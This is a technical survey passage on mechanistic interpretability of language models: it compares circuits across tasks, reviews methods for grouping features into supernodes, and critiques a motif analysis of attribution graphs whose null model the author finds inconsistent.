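Hanna, Belinkov and Pezzelle (2025), in *Are formal and functional linguistic mechanisms dissociated in language models?*, applied both measures to five models with 2–8 billion parameters. Five of their tasks test the form of language, such as making a verb agree with its subject or giving the plural of an invented word. The others, which include IOI, Colored Objects, Greater-Than and capitals, test reasoning, knowledge or keeping track of a situation. Some neuroscientists argue that the human brain processes the form of language in a distinct network, and the researchers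 wanted to know whether language models have anything similar. For each task they took the smallest set of top-ranked edges that recovered at least 85% of the model's performance. The median scores for pairs of different tasks were:

| Pair of tasks | Jaccard index | Cross-task faithfulness |
|---|---|---|
| Both formal | 0.15 | 0.11 |
| Both functional | 0.11 | 0.14 |
| One of each | 0.11 | 0.01 in one direction, 0.05 in the other |

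Circuits for formal tasks overlap with one another hardly more than they do with circuits for functional tasks. Testing whether one task's circuit can perform another task separates the two kinds more clearly. When the researchers clustered the tasks by which circuits could perform them, the five formal tasks formed one group. They also did so when the circuits were built from whole components or from neurons.

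Hanna and colleagues think transfer is informative because it accounts for each edge's importance. The Jaccard index gives every edge the same weight. If two circuits share only a few edges, but those edges are the most important ones, the circuits would transfer better than their overlap suggests.

Still, a median of 0.11 means that the circuit for one formal task typically recovers only about a ninth of the model's performance on another. The clusters show that formal tasks resemble each other more than they resemble functional tasks, but most of what each circuit does evidently helps little with the others. The results for IOI and Colored Objects are also less encouraging than those from GPT-2 Medium. These two tasks and a third, about which box contains an object, had an average overlap of 0.27, one of the highest in the study, but the group was much harder to make out in the transfer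 scores.

Some of the overlap comes from parts common to all circuits. Every circuit included every MLP block, and most of the edges shared by all circuits connected two MLP blocks. Removing these shared edges shrank the circuits by at least half but lowered the median overlap only from 0.11 to 0.10.

High transfer scores can also have trivial causes, most obviously the circuit's size. In Mondorf and colleagues' study, the largest circuit is for putting the second string before the first, and it keeps 39% of activations. It reached 88% on removing the second string, 64% on joining the strings in their original order and 41% on removing the first string. It may contain reusable parts, or it may just leave enough of the model intact to do the other tasks. A random circuit of the same size and composition would provide a comparison.

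Leaving out components can also raise the score. In GPT-2 Small, the negative mover heads lower the logit of the correct name in IOI. A circuit from another task that omits these heads could score higher on IOI, even though it lacks part of the model's mechanism.

### Whether overlap predicts transfer or accuracy

Other studies suggest that the Jaccard index is a poor guide to transfer, since circuits with an index of about 0.4 can transfer almost completely or very little. Circuits for copying rare and common words in Pythia-1.4b have an index of only 0.37, but they are about as accurate on each other's prompts as on their own. Makou and colleagues found the same for agreement between subject and verb. Edges found only for words of one frequency band worked for other bands almost as well as the edges common to the bands, with relative scores of 0.94–0.99. By contrast, *Data-driven Circuit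 Discovery for Interpretability of Language Models* reports variants of a single task whose circuits fail to transfer in either direction, although the average overlap between variants was similar or higher.

These studies differ in their models, methods and circuit sizes, so they don't rule out a weak relationship. Overlap tends to be higher between tasks that are obviously related. Li and Subramani found the most overlap between their two sets of science questions, among both components and neurons. In Hanna and colleagues' study, naming a country's capital and naming a capital's country had an index of 0.43. But related tasks also tend to have similar prompts.

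There is less evidence about accuracy, and it concerns similarity between circuits within one task. Sun found that a model generalises better on a task when its circuits for different parts of the task are alike, as in addition with operands of different lengths. Dissimilar circuits may therefore be a warning sign of poor generalisation on that task. But a model can do badly on a new task even if its circuit resembles that of a task it has mastered. GPT-2 Medium shares most of its important heads between IOI and Colored Objects, yet it ranks the right name above the wrong one on every IOI prompt and gives the wrong colour about half the time.

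## Grouping features that recur across graphs

A researcher can compare a few dozen attention heads by hand, but a graph built from features has far more nodes. *Automatically Interpreting Attribution Graphs via Probe Prompting* (Birardi and Paulo, 2026) reports that the graph for a short factual prompt in Gemma-2-2B usually has 600 to 5,000 features, and that an experienced researcher needs about two hours to read one. To make a graph readable, researchers sort its features into supernodes, which are groups of features that seem to play the same role, such as all those that respond to Texas. To find reuse, they must also decide which supernodes in different graphs correspond.

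### Why matching feature indices is not enough

The simplest way to compare two graphs is to look for features with the same index in both. This undercounts reuse if the dictionary represents one concept with different features on different prompts.

One cause is feature splitting, in which one feature of a small dictionary becomes two or more narrower features in a larger one. *A is for Absorption* (2024) detects splitting with probes, simple classifiers that read only a few features. A probe is trained to recognise tokens that begin with a certain letter, first using one feature and then two. If the second feature improves the score by more than a set threshold, the dictionary has split the concept. In the tests on Gemma, this happened for "L" but not for "N".

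In feature absorption, a general feature fails to activate on some inputs where it should, because a narrower feature already represents the same information. For example, a feature for "starts with L" might not activate on "lion" if the feature for "lion" already includes information about the first letter. Absorption is more common in wider and sparser dictionaries.

Suppose a Texas feature fires on "Houston" but not on "Dallas", because a Dallas feature has absorbed it. The graphs for the two cities may have no Texas feature in common, even if the model looks up the state in the same way. Looser grouping avoids this problem but can make it look as if the model reuses a component when it doesn't. If all features for cities, rivers and countries go into one supernode called "place", almost any two questions about geography will seem to share a step.

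### Probe prompting

Birardi and Paulo group features by how they respond when the context changes. Their method, probe prompting, has five steps:

1. Build the attribution graph for a prompt such as "The capital of the state containing Dallas is", and keep the most influential features until they account for 95% of the total influence.
2. Have a language model list the main concepts and write four or five probe prompts about them in similar wording, such as "The capital city of Texas is Austin" and "A state in the United States is Texas".
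3. Run the probes and summarise each feature's activity in a signature. This records how often the feature peaks on the same token, how many different tokens it peaks on, whether these are content words or function words such as "is" and "the", and how widely its activity spreads.
4. Use fixed rules to give each feature a role and a name.
5. Merge features with the same role and name into a supernode. Leave out any feature whose role or name is consistent in fewer than 60% of the probes.

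The rules distinguish four roles:

- **Dictionary** features peak on the same word in at least 80% of the probes and take their name from it, such as "Texas".
- **Say-X** features are in layer 7 or later and peak mainly on function words. They take their name from a nearby content word, as in "Say (Austin)".
- **Relationship** features are active across much of the prompt and have names such as "(capital) related".
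- **Concept** features peak on several related content words.

Testing a feature on the probes can correct an interpretation based on a single prompt. One feature in layer 20 peaks on "is", "the" and "as" across the probes, each time just before "capital", so it is named "Say (capital)" under the rules. On the Dallas prompt alone, it peaks on "is" and looks like a detector for that word.

The rules grouped 458 of the Dallas graph's 1,182 features into eight supernodes. The replacement score, counting only paths through the grouped features, was 0.53. A version made by hand, with 21 features in five supernodes, scored 0.30.

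To compare two graphs, Birardi and Paulo look for scaffold features, which appear in both graphs and belong to the same supernode in each. The graphs for Dallas and Oakland share 148 features, of which 119 are scaffold features that carry about half of the influence in each graph. The other 29 change supernode, and for 25 of them the new supernode's name fits the new question. For example, 15 features move from "Say (Austin)" to "Say (Sacramento)". These 15 count as shared if features are matched by index, but not if they are matched by supernode name. They may promote the capital of whichever state the prompt concerns, in which case both names are too narrow.

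The Dallas and Oakland graphs have more features in common than most pairs. The table gives the average overlap for pairs of entities in four domains, and the share of common features that keep their supernode, change it to suit the new question, or change it inconsistently.

| Domain | Jaccard index | Same supernode | Suitable change | Inconsistent |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| US states | 0.47 | 76.6% | 16.2% | 7.3% |
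| Books | 0.31 | 47.5% | 12.8% | 39.7% |
| Products | 0.36 | 65.2% | 16.5% | 18.4% |
| Paintings | 0.29 | 71.0% | 9.9% | 19.1% |

The overlap exceeds chance in every domain. For US states it falls from 0.54 in early layers to 0.29 in late ones, where the model produces the particular answer. But each pair comes from a single domain, so its prompts ask for the same kind of fact in similar words. Part of the scaffold probably represents the wording, like the features that recur across indirect object prompts in Li and Subramani's study. Comparing prompts from different domains, such as capitals and company founders, would test reuse better.

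### Testing the supernodes by swapping entities

Birardi and Paulo ran 44,596 interventions to test whether the supernodes affect the output as their names suggest. For example, to make the model answer a question about Indiana with the capital of Minnesota, they suppressed features named after the Indiana city, the state or its capital, and amplified the corresponding features from the Minnesota graph. They compared the results with two controls. The first used random features from outside the supernodes, matching the number of supernode features in each layer. The second used the most influential features, regardless of name, adding them until their total influence matched that of the supernodes.

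| Domain | Pairs | Success with supernodes | Random features | Most influential features |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| US states | 2,450 | 72.8% | 0.7% | 4.2% |
| Books | 90 | 77.8% | 0.0% | 4.4% |
| Products | 132 | 41.7% | 7.6% | 1.1% |
| Paintings | 90 | 18.9% | 1.1% | 7.1% |

The supernodes' advantage over the most influential features could be due to chance for paintings. In the other domains it is too large to be chance, but the supernodes also had more attempts. Their figures use the best result for each pair across seven combinations of supernodes and a range of strengths. The random control had three sets per pair and the control for influence had only one, though both were also tested at a range of strengths. With all the supernodes at one fixed strength, success falls to 31.4% for states and 6.7% for books.

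A separate experiment, with Texas as the target and the other 49 states as sources, helps show what the extra attempts contributed. Sets of the 21, 100 or 200 most influential features succeeded for 2–12% of the states. When Birardi and Paulo sorted the same features by the pipeline's labels and tried all seven combinations, success rose to 63–82%. Supernodes with shuffled labels never succeeded, even with seven combinations, so correct sorting seems to matter more than the number of attempts.

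Removing an answer was much easier than installing a new one. Intervening on random features removed the original answer in 83% of state pairs, compared with 93% for supernodes, so removing an answer is weak evidence that an analyst has found the right features.

The swaps mainly manipulate features tied to one entity, so they don't establish that scaffold features have the same function in every graph. Establishing that would require intervening on the scaffold features themselves. The method is also untested on questions other than two-step factual ones and on models other than Gemma-2-2B.

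### Matching features by the texts that activate them

Two features from different layers are hard to compare directly, because the same direction can mean different things in each layer. Cao, Do and Thai (2026), in *Semantic Optimal Transport for Sparse Autoencoder Feature Matching and Circuit Compression*, compare the texts that activate them instead. For each feature, they find the token positions in a corpus where it is most active and weight each position by its activation, so that the weights add up to 1. Each position also has a vector $z$, which joins the model's hidden states at that token from all layers. The distance between features $i$ and $j$ is the lowest cost of turning one set of weights into the other:

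$$D(i,j) = \min_{\pi} \sum_{p,q} \pi_{pq}\, c(z_p, z_q)$$

Here $\pi_{pq}$ is the weight moved from position $p$ of feature $i$ to position $q$ of feature $j$, and $c$ is the cost of moving one unit of weight between those positions. The total moved out of each position must equal feature $i$'s weight there, and the total moved into each position must equal feature $j$'s weight there. Suppose one feature has weights of 0.6 on a passage about Dallas and 0.4 on one about Houston, while another has 0.5 on each. If the cost between the passages is 1, moving 0.1 from Dallas to Houston makes the first feature's weights match the second's, so their distance is 0.1. A third feature with all its weight on a passage about violins, at a cost of 5 from both other passages, has a distance of 5 from either feature.

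The method compresses a circuit by dividing its features into a chosen number of supernodes so that the average distances within them are small. Cao and colleagues scored the result by having a language model describe half of a supernode's features, then use the description to pick out another feature of that supernode from a set that also included features from other supernodes. When they compressed circuits of 200 features in Gemma-2-2B to 20 supernodes, accuracy was 0.64, compared with 0.62 for the best alternative.

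The advantage was larger for matching single features between layers 12 and 25. A language model judged 34% of the matches to be similar in meaning, compared with 13% for the best alternative. But it judged them by the text that activates the features, which the method also uses. When Cao and colleagues replaced features with their matches inside the model, the prediction loss was about 2.748 for every method, so the better matches in meaning made little difference to the output.

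In the same paper, Cao and colleagues look for "modular feature groups" across circuits. They collect circuits for similar tasks, compress each one, count how often each pair of features falls into the same supernode, and cluster the features by these counts. In circuits for continuing sequences of increasing numbers, one group responds to opening brackets and another contains induction features, the counterparts of induction heads. One feature in layer 18 fires on the "03" that continues the sequence but not on an earlier "02".

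Finding the same two features grouped together in several circuits is less independent evidence than it may seem, because the distance between them comes from the corpus and is the same in every circuit. A close pair will therefore tend to share a supernode wherever both features appear. The repetition does show that both features recur in circuits for the task. Cao and colleagues support the groups with examples of activating text, but showing that a group's members work together would require an ablation.

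### Features that fire together

Features can be grouped by how often they fire together, without attribution graphs or feature descriptions. In *The Geometry of Concepts*, Li, Michaud and colleagues (2025) ran 50,000 documents through Gemma-2-2B and counted how often each pair of about 16,000 features in layer 12 fired within the same block of 256 tokens. They used these counts to compute an affinity for each pair, which serves as the weight of the edge between the two features.

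The choice of affinity matters because frequent features often coincide by chance. Suppose that two unrelated features each fire in 900 of 1,000 blocks. They will coincide in about 810 blocks, which gives a Jaccard index of 0.82. The phi coefficient corrects for this:

$$\phi = \frac{n_{11}n_{00} - n_{10}n_{01}}{\sqrt{n_{1\cdot}\,n_{0\cdot}\,n_{\cdot 1}\,n_{\cdot 0}}}$$

Here $n_{11}$ is the number of blocks where both features fire, $n_{00}$ is the number where neither does, and $n_{10}$ and $n_{01}$ are the numbers where only one does. The denominator contains, for each feature, the number of blocks where it fires and the number where it doesn't. In this example the numerator is $810 \times 10 - 90 \times 90 = 0$, so $\phi$ is 0.

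Li and colleagues then applied spectral clustering. This method uses eigenvectors of a matrix built from the affinities to place strongly connected features close together, then divides them into clusters. With two clusters, one contained features for code and mathematics, and the other contained features for English text. The clusters also matched the directions of the features' decoder vectors far better than shuffled labels did.

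Features that fire together may not be part of the same computation. Features for brackets and for variable names, for example, may fire in the same documents simply because both are common in code. Features with the same inputs can also have opposite effects, with one promoting an answer that the other suppresses. Two features that do the same job on different inputs may never fire together, so grouping features by co-activation can miss reuse as well as falsely indicate it.

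Deng, Hu and colleagues (2025) use a finer measure and add interventions in *Sparse Feature Coactivation Reveals Causal Semantic Modules in Large Language Models*. For each prompt, they connect two features in adjacent layers of Gemma 2 2B if the correlation between their activations across the tokens is above 0.9. They then remove features that fire on more than 1% of tokens in ordinary text and treat each remaining connected group as a module. High correlations are easy to obtain on short prompts. If "China" appears once in a prompt, two features that fire only on that word have a correlation of 1, whatever their effects on later layers.

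The modules were nevertheless consistent. The main China module was identical for questions about the country's capital and its currency. To test what the modules do, Deng and colleagues ablated the one for the concept or relation in the prompt and amplified another. If the prompt asks for China's capital, replacing the China module with the Nigeria module should make the model name Nigeria's capital, and replacing the capital module with the language module should make it name China's language. They worded the test prompts differently from those that had produced the modules.

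| Task | New concept | New relation | Both |
|---|---|---|---|
| Facts about countries | 96% | 93% | 90% |
| Translating words | 75% | 98% | 64% |
| Transforming verbs | 48% | 23% | 19% |

For countries, separate modules for a concept and a relation can evidently be recombined. The method worked less well for verbs, where it always failed to switch the relation to synonyms, antonyms or the past tense. Single modules weren't enough for translation or verbs, so Deng and colleagues combined several modules for each concept and relation.

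A grouping method can instead include causes and effects from the start. Arora, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *ADAG*, describe each neuron on each prompt with two lists: how much each input token contributed to its activation, and how much the neuron contributed to each likely output. If the cosine similarity between two neurons' input lists is $a$ and that between their output lists is $b$, their overall similarity is

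$$s = \frac{2ab}{a+b}$$

with negative values of $a$ and $b$ set to zero. Neurons with $a = 0.9$ and $b = 0.6$ have a similarity of 0.72. If $b$ is $-0.8$, the similarity is 0, although the neurons respond to nearly the same tokens. The method averages $s$ over the prompts where both neurons appear and applies spectral clustering.

When Llama 3.1 8B Instruct answered questions about state capitals, only 0.1% of pairs within the 16 clusters had opposite effects on every output, compared with 14–20% for standard clustering methods that join the two lists into one. The clusters still weren't clearly separate, with a silhouette score of 0.07 on a scale from −1 to 1. Arora and colleagues also found clusters responsible for a jailbreak that elicits harmful medical advice, and could use them to steer the model.

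### Features shared by in-context tasks

Grouping is unnecessary if the same features are active throughout several tasks. Hoang, Chatterjee and colleagues (2026), in *Sparse Autoencoders Encode Both Concepts and Functions*, looked for such features in layer 12 of Gemma-2-2B on four tasks that depend on information in the prompt:

- **Sequence copying:** the model repeats the word that followed an earlier sequence of random words.
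- **Word content:** it gives the label that the prompt assigns to certain trigger words.
- **PrOntoQA:** it completes an invented rule such as "Every storpist is a stopin".
- **Token translation:** it translates a word after several examples.

Each task had 50,000 examples in 1,000 families. The examples in a family share a template, a set of demonstrations or a mapping. A feature qualified if it was active at the final token in at least 90% of all examples and if, in at least 90% of families, it was active at that token in at least 90% of the family's examples. Of about 65,000 features, 4–78 qualified per task, depending on the type of sparse autoencoder.

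Some features qualified for several tasks. With a TopK autoencoder, which keeps a fixed number of features active, the 5 features for copying and the 9 for word content had 4 in common, a Jaccard index of 0.40. With a ReLU autoencoder, no two tasks had an index above 0.13. The apparent amount of reuse therefore depends on the autoencoder as well as the model.

None of these features belonged to the set that Hoang and colleagues found for recalling which country a city is in. This is weak evidence of separation for the TopK autoencoder, because random sets of the same sizes would share only about two features. The evidence is stronger for the ReLU autoencoder, where random sets would share around 20. Even there, the lack of overlap may partly reflect how the features were selected, since the factual features came from a learned mask rather than the 90% rule.

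To test whether the features matter, Hoang and colleagues ablated each task's whole set at the final token, using only examples that the model had answered correctly. For comparison, they ablated 20 random sets of the same size and similar activity. Ablating the task's features did more damage than ablating random sets did on average, for all four tasks and all three types of autoencoder. Removing the 9 TopK features for word content lowered accuracy from 100% to 18.4%, while removing random sets lowered it to 93.6%. The difference was small for copying with the ReLU autoencoder, where accuracy was 95.7% without the task's features and 98.3% without random sets.

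The sets are clearly important, but these ablations don't isolate the shared features, so most of the damage could come from features specific to one task. A direct test would ablate only the 4 features common to copying and word content and measure the effect on both tasks. Even then, the features might detect that an answer comes next without helping to find it.

Hoang and colleagues also ablated features one at a time and compared the resulting changes in the logits across prompts. The features from the in-context tasks rarely pushed the output in a consistent direction. A feature that helps to copy whatever word the prompt supplies would behave this way, but so would a feature with no fixed function. To tell these apart, a researcher would have to predict from each prompt which token the feature should promote.

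### How well language models annotate graphs

Language models can now do much of the grouping that people did by hand. In *LLMs Can Annotate Attribution Graphs*, Patel, Zhang and Hu (2026) had GPT-5 mini describe each feature in a Gemma-2-2B graph from five activating texts and the tokens it promotes or suppresses. GPT-5 mini then formed supernodes from the 50 most influential features, assigned the others in batches, and merged or removed groups. This cost about \$0.05 for graphs with 40–80 features and \$0.60 for graphs with about 585.

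The researchers scored the supernodes on 15 graphs that people had already annotated. In one test, a language model read a description of a supernode and had to pick which of ten features belonged to it. It succeeded 81% of the time for automatic groups based on the top 50 features, 67% for groups made by people, and 22% for random groups. In another test, which involved recognising texts that activate the features, automatic groups and groups made by people both scored about 82%. These scores measure how well a description fits a group's features, so a group can score well without having a single function.

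Patel and colleagues also tested the method on 100 two-step questions about capitals, and found a supernode for the intermediate state or country for 97 of them. Suppressing this supernode lowered the probability of the right answer, and doubling its activity raised that probability. The method did less well on arithmetic, where the labels were too coarse to capture the structure that earlier research had found. It also ignores layers, token positions and the edges of the graph, so two supernodes called "addition" in different graphs could contain features that do different things.

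For reuse, an analyst can treat matching labels as candidates and then apply the kind of intervention that suits the claim. The methods differ in how much of that work they have already done:

| Source | What is grouped | Signal | Causal test |
|---|---|---|---|
| Birardi and Paulo | Transcoder features | Responses to probe prompts | Entity swaps, with random and influence-matched controls |
| Cao and colleagues | Autoencoder features | Similarity of activating texts | Replacing features with their matches |
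| Li and colleagues | Autoencoder features in one layer | Firing in the same block of text | None |
| Deng and colleagues | Autoencoder features in adjacent layers | Correlation across the tokens of a prompt | Ablation and steering of modules |
| Arora and colleagues | MLP neurons | Causes of activation and effects on output | Steering of clusters |
| Hoang and colleagues | Autoencoder features in one layer | Activity in at least 90% of examples | Joint ablation, with matched random sets |
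| Patel and colleagues | Transcoder features | Written descriptions | Steering of the intermediate step |

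## Searching graphs for recurring wiring patterns

Motif analysis searches for wiring patterns that recur with different features, such as the triangle in the Dallas example. Matching features between graphs can't reveal these patterns, so motif analysis ignores what the nodes represent and counts how often each pattern of connections appears.

### Counting patterns of three nodes

Three nodes in a directed graph can form 16 distinct patterns, from no edges to two-way links between every pair. A triad census counts how often each pattern occurs in a graph. According to *On the Role of Triadic Substructures in Complex Networks* (2016), social scientists used these counts before network biologists did, as evidence that people's ties to one another do not form independently.

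*Network motifs in the transcriptional regulation network of Escherichia coli* (Shen-Orr, Milo and colleagues, 2002) borrowed the word "motif" from the analysis of genetic sequences and applied it to networks. It found more feed-forward loops in the bacterium's network than in randomised versions of that network. Milo and colleagues then extended the search to other kinds of network.

The randomised graphs usually keep the number of incoming and outgoing edges at every node, called its degrees. One way to make them is to pick two edges, $A \to B$ and $C \to D$, replace them with $A \to D$ and $C \to B$, and repeat this many times. The analyst counts each pattern in a large sample of such graphs and computes a Z-score. In the notation of *Multilayer Network of Language* (2015), which applies the method to networks built from language, the score for pattern $i$ is

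$$Z_i = \frac{N_i^{\mathrm{orig}} - \langle N_i^{\mathrm{rand}}\rangle}{\sigma_i^{\mathrm{rand}}}$$

where $N_i^{\mathrm{orig}}$ is the count in the real graph, and $\langle N_i^{\mathrm{rand}}\rangle$ and $\sigma_i^{\mathrm{rand}}$ are the average and standard deviation of the counts in the random graphs. A pattern with a large positive score is a motif.

Z-scores tend to grow with the size of the network, so a large network can look more structured than a small one with the same design. Milo, Itzkovitz and colleagues (2004), in *Superfamilies of Evolved and Designed Networks*, therefore compared networks by their significance profiles. A significance profile divides every Z-score by the length of the whole list:

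$$SP_i = \frac{Z_i}{\sqrt{\sum_j Z_j^2}}$$

If a small network has scores of 3 and 4 for two patterns and a large one has 30 and 40, both have the profile (0.6, 0.8). Milo and colleagues used these profiles to sort networks of very different sizes and origins into a few "superfamilies". But normalisation also gives the profile (0.6, 0.8) to scores of 0.3 and 0.4, which are pure noise, so an analyst should check that the original scores are large before comparing profiles.

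Every edge in an attribution graph runs forward, which rules out the cycle and the nine patterns with a two-way link. Six of the 16 patterns remain, and four of those connect all three nodes. The codes below are the standard ones, used in the network library igraph.

| Code | Wiring | Description |
|---|---|---|
| 021D | $A \leftarrow B \to C$ | One node feeds two others |
| 021U | $A \to B \leftarrow C$ | Two nodes feed a third |
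| 021C | $A \to B \to C$ | Chain |
| 030T | $A \to B \to C$ and $A \to C$ | Feed-forward loop |

### Mining for patterns with labels

Frequent subgraph mining keeps the identity of the nodes, which a motif search discards. It takes a collection of graphs with labelled nodes and finds every labelled pattern whose support, the share of graphs that contain it, meets a chosen threshold. If 16 of 20 graphs contain an edge from a particular Texas feature to a particular feature that promotes "Austin", the edge has a support of 80%. Each graph counts only once, even if the pattern occurs in it several times.

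Frequent subgraph mining looks for labelled patterns, so its results identify specific features that an analyst can ablate. A motif search, by contrast, can find a thousand feed-forward loops without identifying one feature that two tasks share. Lindsey and colleagues suggest merging the graphs of many prompts to move from single examples to general algorithms, and mining those graphs for labelled patterns would be one form of this.

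Recurring patterns are easier to find in attribution graphs than in most data. When many nodes have the same label, as carbon atoms do in a molecule, a program must try many ways of fitting a pattern onto each graph. If each node's label combines its feature's index with the role of its token position, no label occurs twice in a graph, and the program only has to look up the pattern's edges. The search can start with frequent single edges and add to them, because a pattern can't occur in more graphs than any of its parts.

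Density is a problem here too, because dense graphs can share many edges by chance. If two graphs have 50 features in common, and each graph contains a random 37% of the possible forward edges between those features, they will share about 170 edges.

Recurring edges between features at the same token position also add little information beyond the fact that both features recur. Much of such an edge runs straight along the residual stream, and the strength of that part depends on the source feature's activation and the two features' fixed decoder and encoder vectors. A strong edge on one prompt will therefore tend to reappear whenever both features are active at the same position. Edges that run through attention heads depend more on the prompt, so their recurrence is better evidence of a shared computation.

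### How many loops density alone produces

One graph in the analysis described below has 69 nodes and 876 edges. If the nodes are in a fixed order, 69 nodes allow 2,346 forward edges, so the graph has 37% of them. It also has 52,394 sets of three nodes, and each set forms a feed-forward loop if all three of its possible edges are present. With edges placed at random, the expected number of loops is

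$$52{,}394 \times 0.373^3 \approx 2{,}700$$

The *E. coli* network has only 0.6% of its possible forward edges. The same calculation therefore predicts only two or three loops, even though the network's 424 nodes form 240 times as many sets of three as the attribution graph's nodes do. Forty loops would be remarkable in the *E. coli* network, but forty more than expected in the attribution graph would be about one standard deviation.

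Random graphs used for comparison with a dense graph have to match it closely, because a small error in the expected density changes the expected count of a wiring pattern by hundreds.

### The analysis of 99 graphs

Michael J. Kenney applied motif analysis to attribution graphs with his open-source tool circuit-motifs. *Interp Explorer, Circuit Tracing w/ Attention, and Weight-Sparse Transformers* (Lin, Chanin and Hanna, 2026) includes the tool in a list of community projects. Kenney reported his results in a forum post that has not been peer reviewed. The post carries an automated rejection notice citing the forum's rule against work that relies heavily on language models. That rule concerns how the text was produced, so the notice is not evidence about whether the figures are right.

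Kenney took 99 graphs from Neuronpedia in nine categories, such as arithmetic, code, factual recall and safety. They have between 24 and 433 nodes and between 82 and 31,265 edges. He compared each with 1,000 random graphs, and these were his main results:

- Feed-forward loops were more common than in the random graphs in all 99 cases, with a mean Z-score of 25.7.
- Chains were more common in 97% of cases, with a mean Z-score of 19.8. (At one point the post describes code 021C as one node feeding two others, but in the standard notation it is the chain.)
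- The significance profiles of different task types had cosine similarities of 0.90 to 0.998.
- When Kenney shuffled the task labels 10,000 times, no two task types turned out to be more alike than chance would produce.

On these figures, all the graphs have much the same wiring, and the profiles do not sort into task-specific clusters.

Kenney's reported scores are inconsistent with his description of the null model. He describes random graphs that keep each node's degrees and the forward order, so that edges only run from earlier to later layers. Such graphs can't contain cycles or two-way links. The real graphs can't contain them either, so for these patterns the count, the average and the standard deviation would all be zero, and the Z-score would be zero divided by zero. Yet Kenney reports mean scores of −15 to −17 for five patterns with two-way links, and reports that cycles were significantly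 rare in 98% of graphs. A score of −15 is possible only if the random graphs contained many two-way links, so the procedure that produced these scores did not preserve forward order.

If the same random graphs produced the scores for feed-forward loops, those scores are unreliable too. A graph with 69 nodes and 876 randomly placed forward edges has about 2,700 of these loops. If the same number of edges can point in any direction, many sets of three nodes form cycles or contain two-way links, and a triad census finds only about 1,100 feed-forward loops, with a standard deviation of about 75. Against this baseline, the random forward graph has a Z-score of about 22, even though it has no structure beyond the direction of its edges. Kenney's score for the real graph of this size, from a prompt asking how to make a bomb, is 19.0.

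The match is partly a coincidence, because his random graphs also keep each node's degrees. In a forward graph, early nodes have mostly outgoing edges and late nodes mostly incoming ones, so keeping the degrees preserves some of the forward order. By a rough calculation, this raises the expected count to about 1,900, still some 800 loops short of what forward order alone produces. The reported enrichment could therefore come entirely from transformers computing in one direction. It could also be real, since a correct null model might still give a positive score, but we can't tell which from the published figures. To find out, anyone with the code could count the cycles in its random graphs and, if there are any, recalculate the Z-scores.

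The similarity between task types has the same weakness. If the reported averages are right, the five patterns with two-way links contribute more to the length of the profile than feed-forward loops and chains combined. All attribution graphs lack those five patterns, so their profiles would be similar whatever the model computed. Kenney also found significant differences between task types in 11 of the 16 patterns. Only six patterns can occur in a forward graph (the four in the table, a single edge and no edge), so at least five of the 11 are patterns that no attribution graph contains. The differences in those patterns must come from the random graphs, perhaps because graphs for different tasks differ in size or density.

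Two of his robustness checks suggest that the profiles depend heavily on how the graphs are built. Changing the pruning threshold for a single graph gave profiles with similarities of 0.84 to 0.99, a wider range than he found between task types. He also compared 21 prompts traced in Claude Haiku with both cross-layer and per-layer transcoders. The average profiles were nearly identical, but prompts with relatively many feed-forward loops under one type of transcoder did not tend to have relatively many under the other (the correlation was close to zero). The differences between prompts therefore do not seem to be a stable property of the model.

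### Null models that fit the architecture

*A Path Already Walked* (2026), an anonymous workshop submission that reports no experiments, proposes that a null model for transformer graphs should preserve the relevant architecture, density, node degrees and layer order. It also proposes rejecting a claim about a graph's shape if the statistic supporting it is no higher than in the null model, or if that statistic predicts nothing beyond what a simple count of components predicts.

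With a small change, the edge-swapping procedure meets most of these requirements. The program exchanges the targets of two edges only if their sources are in the same layer and their targets are in the same layer. Every edge still runs forward, each node keeps its degrees, and the number of edges between any two layers stays the same.

The null model should also account for token positions. *On the Role of Triadic Substructures in Complex Networks* cites evidence that ignoring blocks or hierarchies in a network can create false motifs. Token positions are natural blocks in an attribution graph. Suppose a graph has 60 features, ten at each of six positions, with 90% of the possible forward edges within each position and none between positions. It will have about 525 feed-forward loops, while a null model that preserves forward order and density, but not positions, predicts about 89. The excess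 would show only that features at the same position connect more often than features at different positions.

A null model can preserve only so much of a graph's structure. A graph of 69 nodes spread over 26 layers and eight positions has, on average, one node for every three combinations of layer and position. If the null model preserved both exactly, hardly any swaps would be possible, the random graphs would be nearly copies of the real one, and no pattern could stand out. For small graphs, the analyst can preserve broad bands of layers instead of single layers, and should report how much the random graphs differ from the original.

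Edge weights matter because pruning depends on them. A node survives pruning only if it has enough influence on the output, so nearly every node in a pruned graph lies on a strong path to the output. Swapping edges after pruning destroys this property, so comparing the real graph with the randomized ones partly measures the effects of pruning. It is better to start from the full graph, shuffle the weights among edges that connect the same pair of layers, recompute every node's influence, apply the same pruning rule and then count patterns. If the pruned random graphs differ from the real one in density, the analyst should adjust the pruning threshold until they match, because the number of loops grows with the cube of the density.

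A few nodes can also account for much of a motif count. Chen, Matejek and colleagues warn in *Algorithmic Tools for Understanding the Motif Structure of Networks* that combinatorial artefacts can make comparisons with a null model misleading. The output node of an attribution graph could easily cause such an artefact. If all 68 other nodes in the graph above fed directly into it, each of the remaining 808 edges would form a feed-forward loop with it. Repeating the count without the output node shows how much of the result depends on it.

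Loop counts in the random graphs may not follow a normal distribution, in which case a Z-score is a misleading measure of how rare the real count is. The share of random graphs with at least as many loops as the real graph is a safer measure, although 1,000 random graphs can't establish a probability much below 0.001. The analysis also needs repeating at several pruning thresholds, because a motif that appears at only one is probably a product of that threshold.

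Even an established tool can randomise graphs incorrectly. The Weizmann Institute's *Network Motif Software* page, which distributes the motif finder from the laboratory that introduced the method, lists a bug, fixed in May 2015, in how the program swapped edges in undirected networks. A quick safeguard is to check that the random graphs have the properties they are supposed to keep.

### Why a universal motif need not be a reused component

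Suppose a correct null model confirmed the result, and every attribution graph had more feed-forward loops than chance predicts. This would describe how the language model's parts connect, but the model could still form those loops from different parts for every task.

The architecture also gives a reason to expect such loops. In the Dallas graph, Kenney's strongest loop has edges from the token "state" to a layer 1 feature and a layer 2 feature, and from the layer 1 feature to the layer 2 feature. The token's vector stays in the residual stream, so a later feature that responds to "state" can read both the vector and whatever an earlier feature has added about it. Any two features that respond to the same word are therefore likely to form a loop with it. Per-layer transcoders make this more common because they often have similar features in several layers. Running the same analysis on a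 randomly initialised model would show how much of the pattern exists before training.

Biologists study feed-forward loops because they can perform functions in a cell, such as filtering out brief signals. When a gene needs signals from both the direct and indirect routes to switch on, a brief pulse ends before the slower indirect signal arrives, so the gene stays off. A transformer computes each feature once per token position, so it has no brief pulses to filter out. An attribution graph also doesn't show whether a feature needs both of its inputs or only one.

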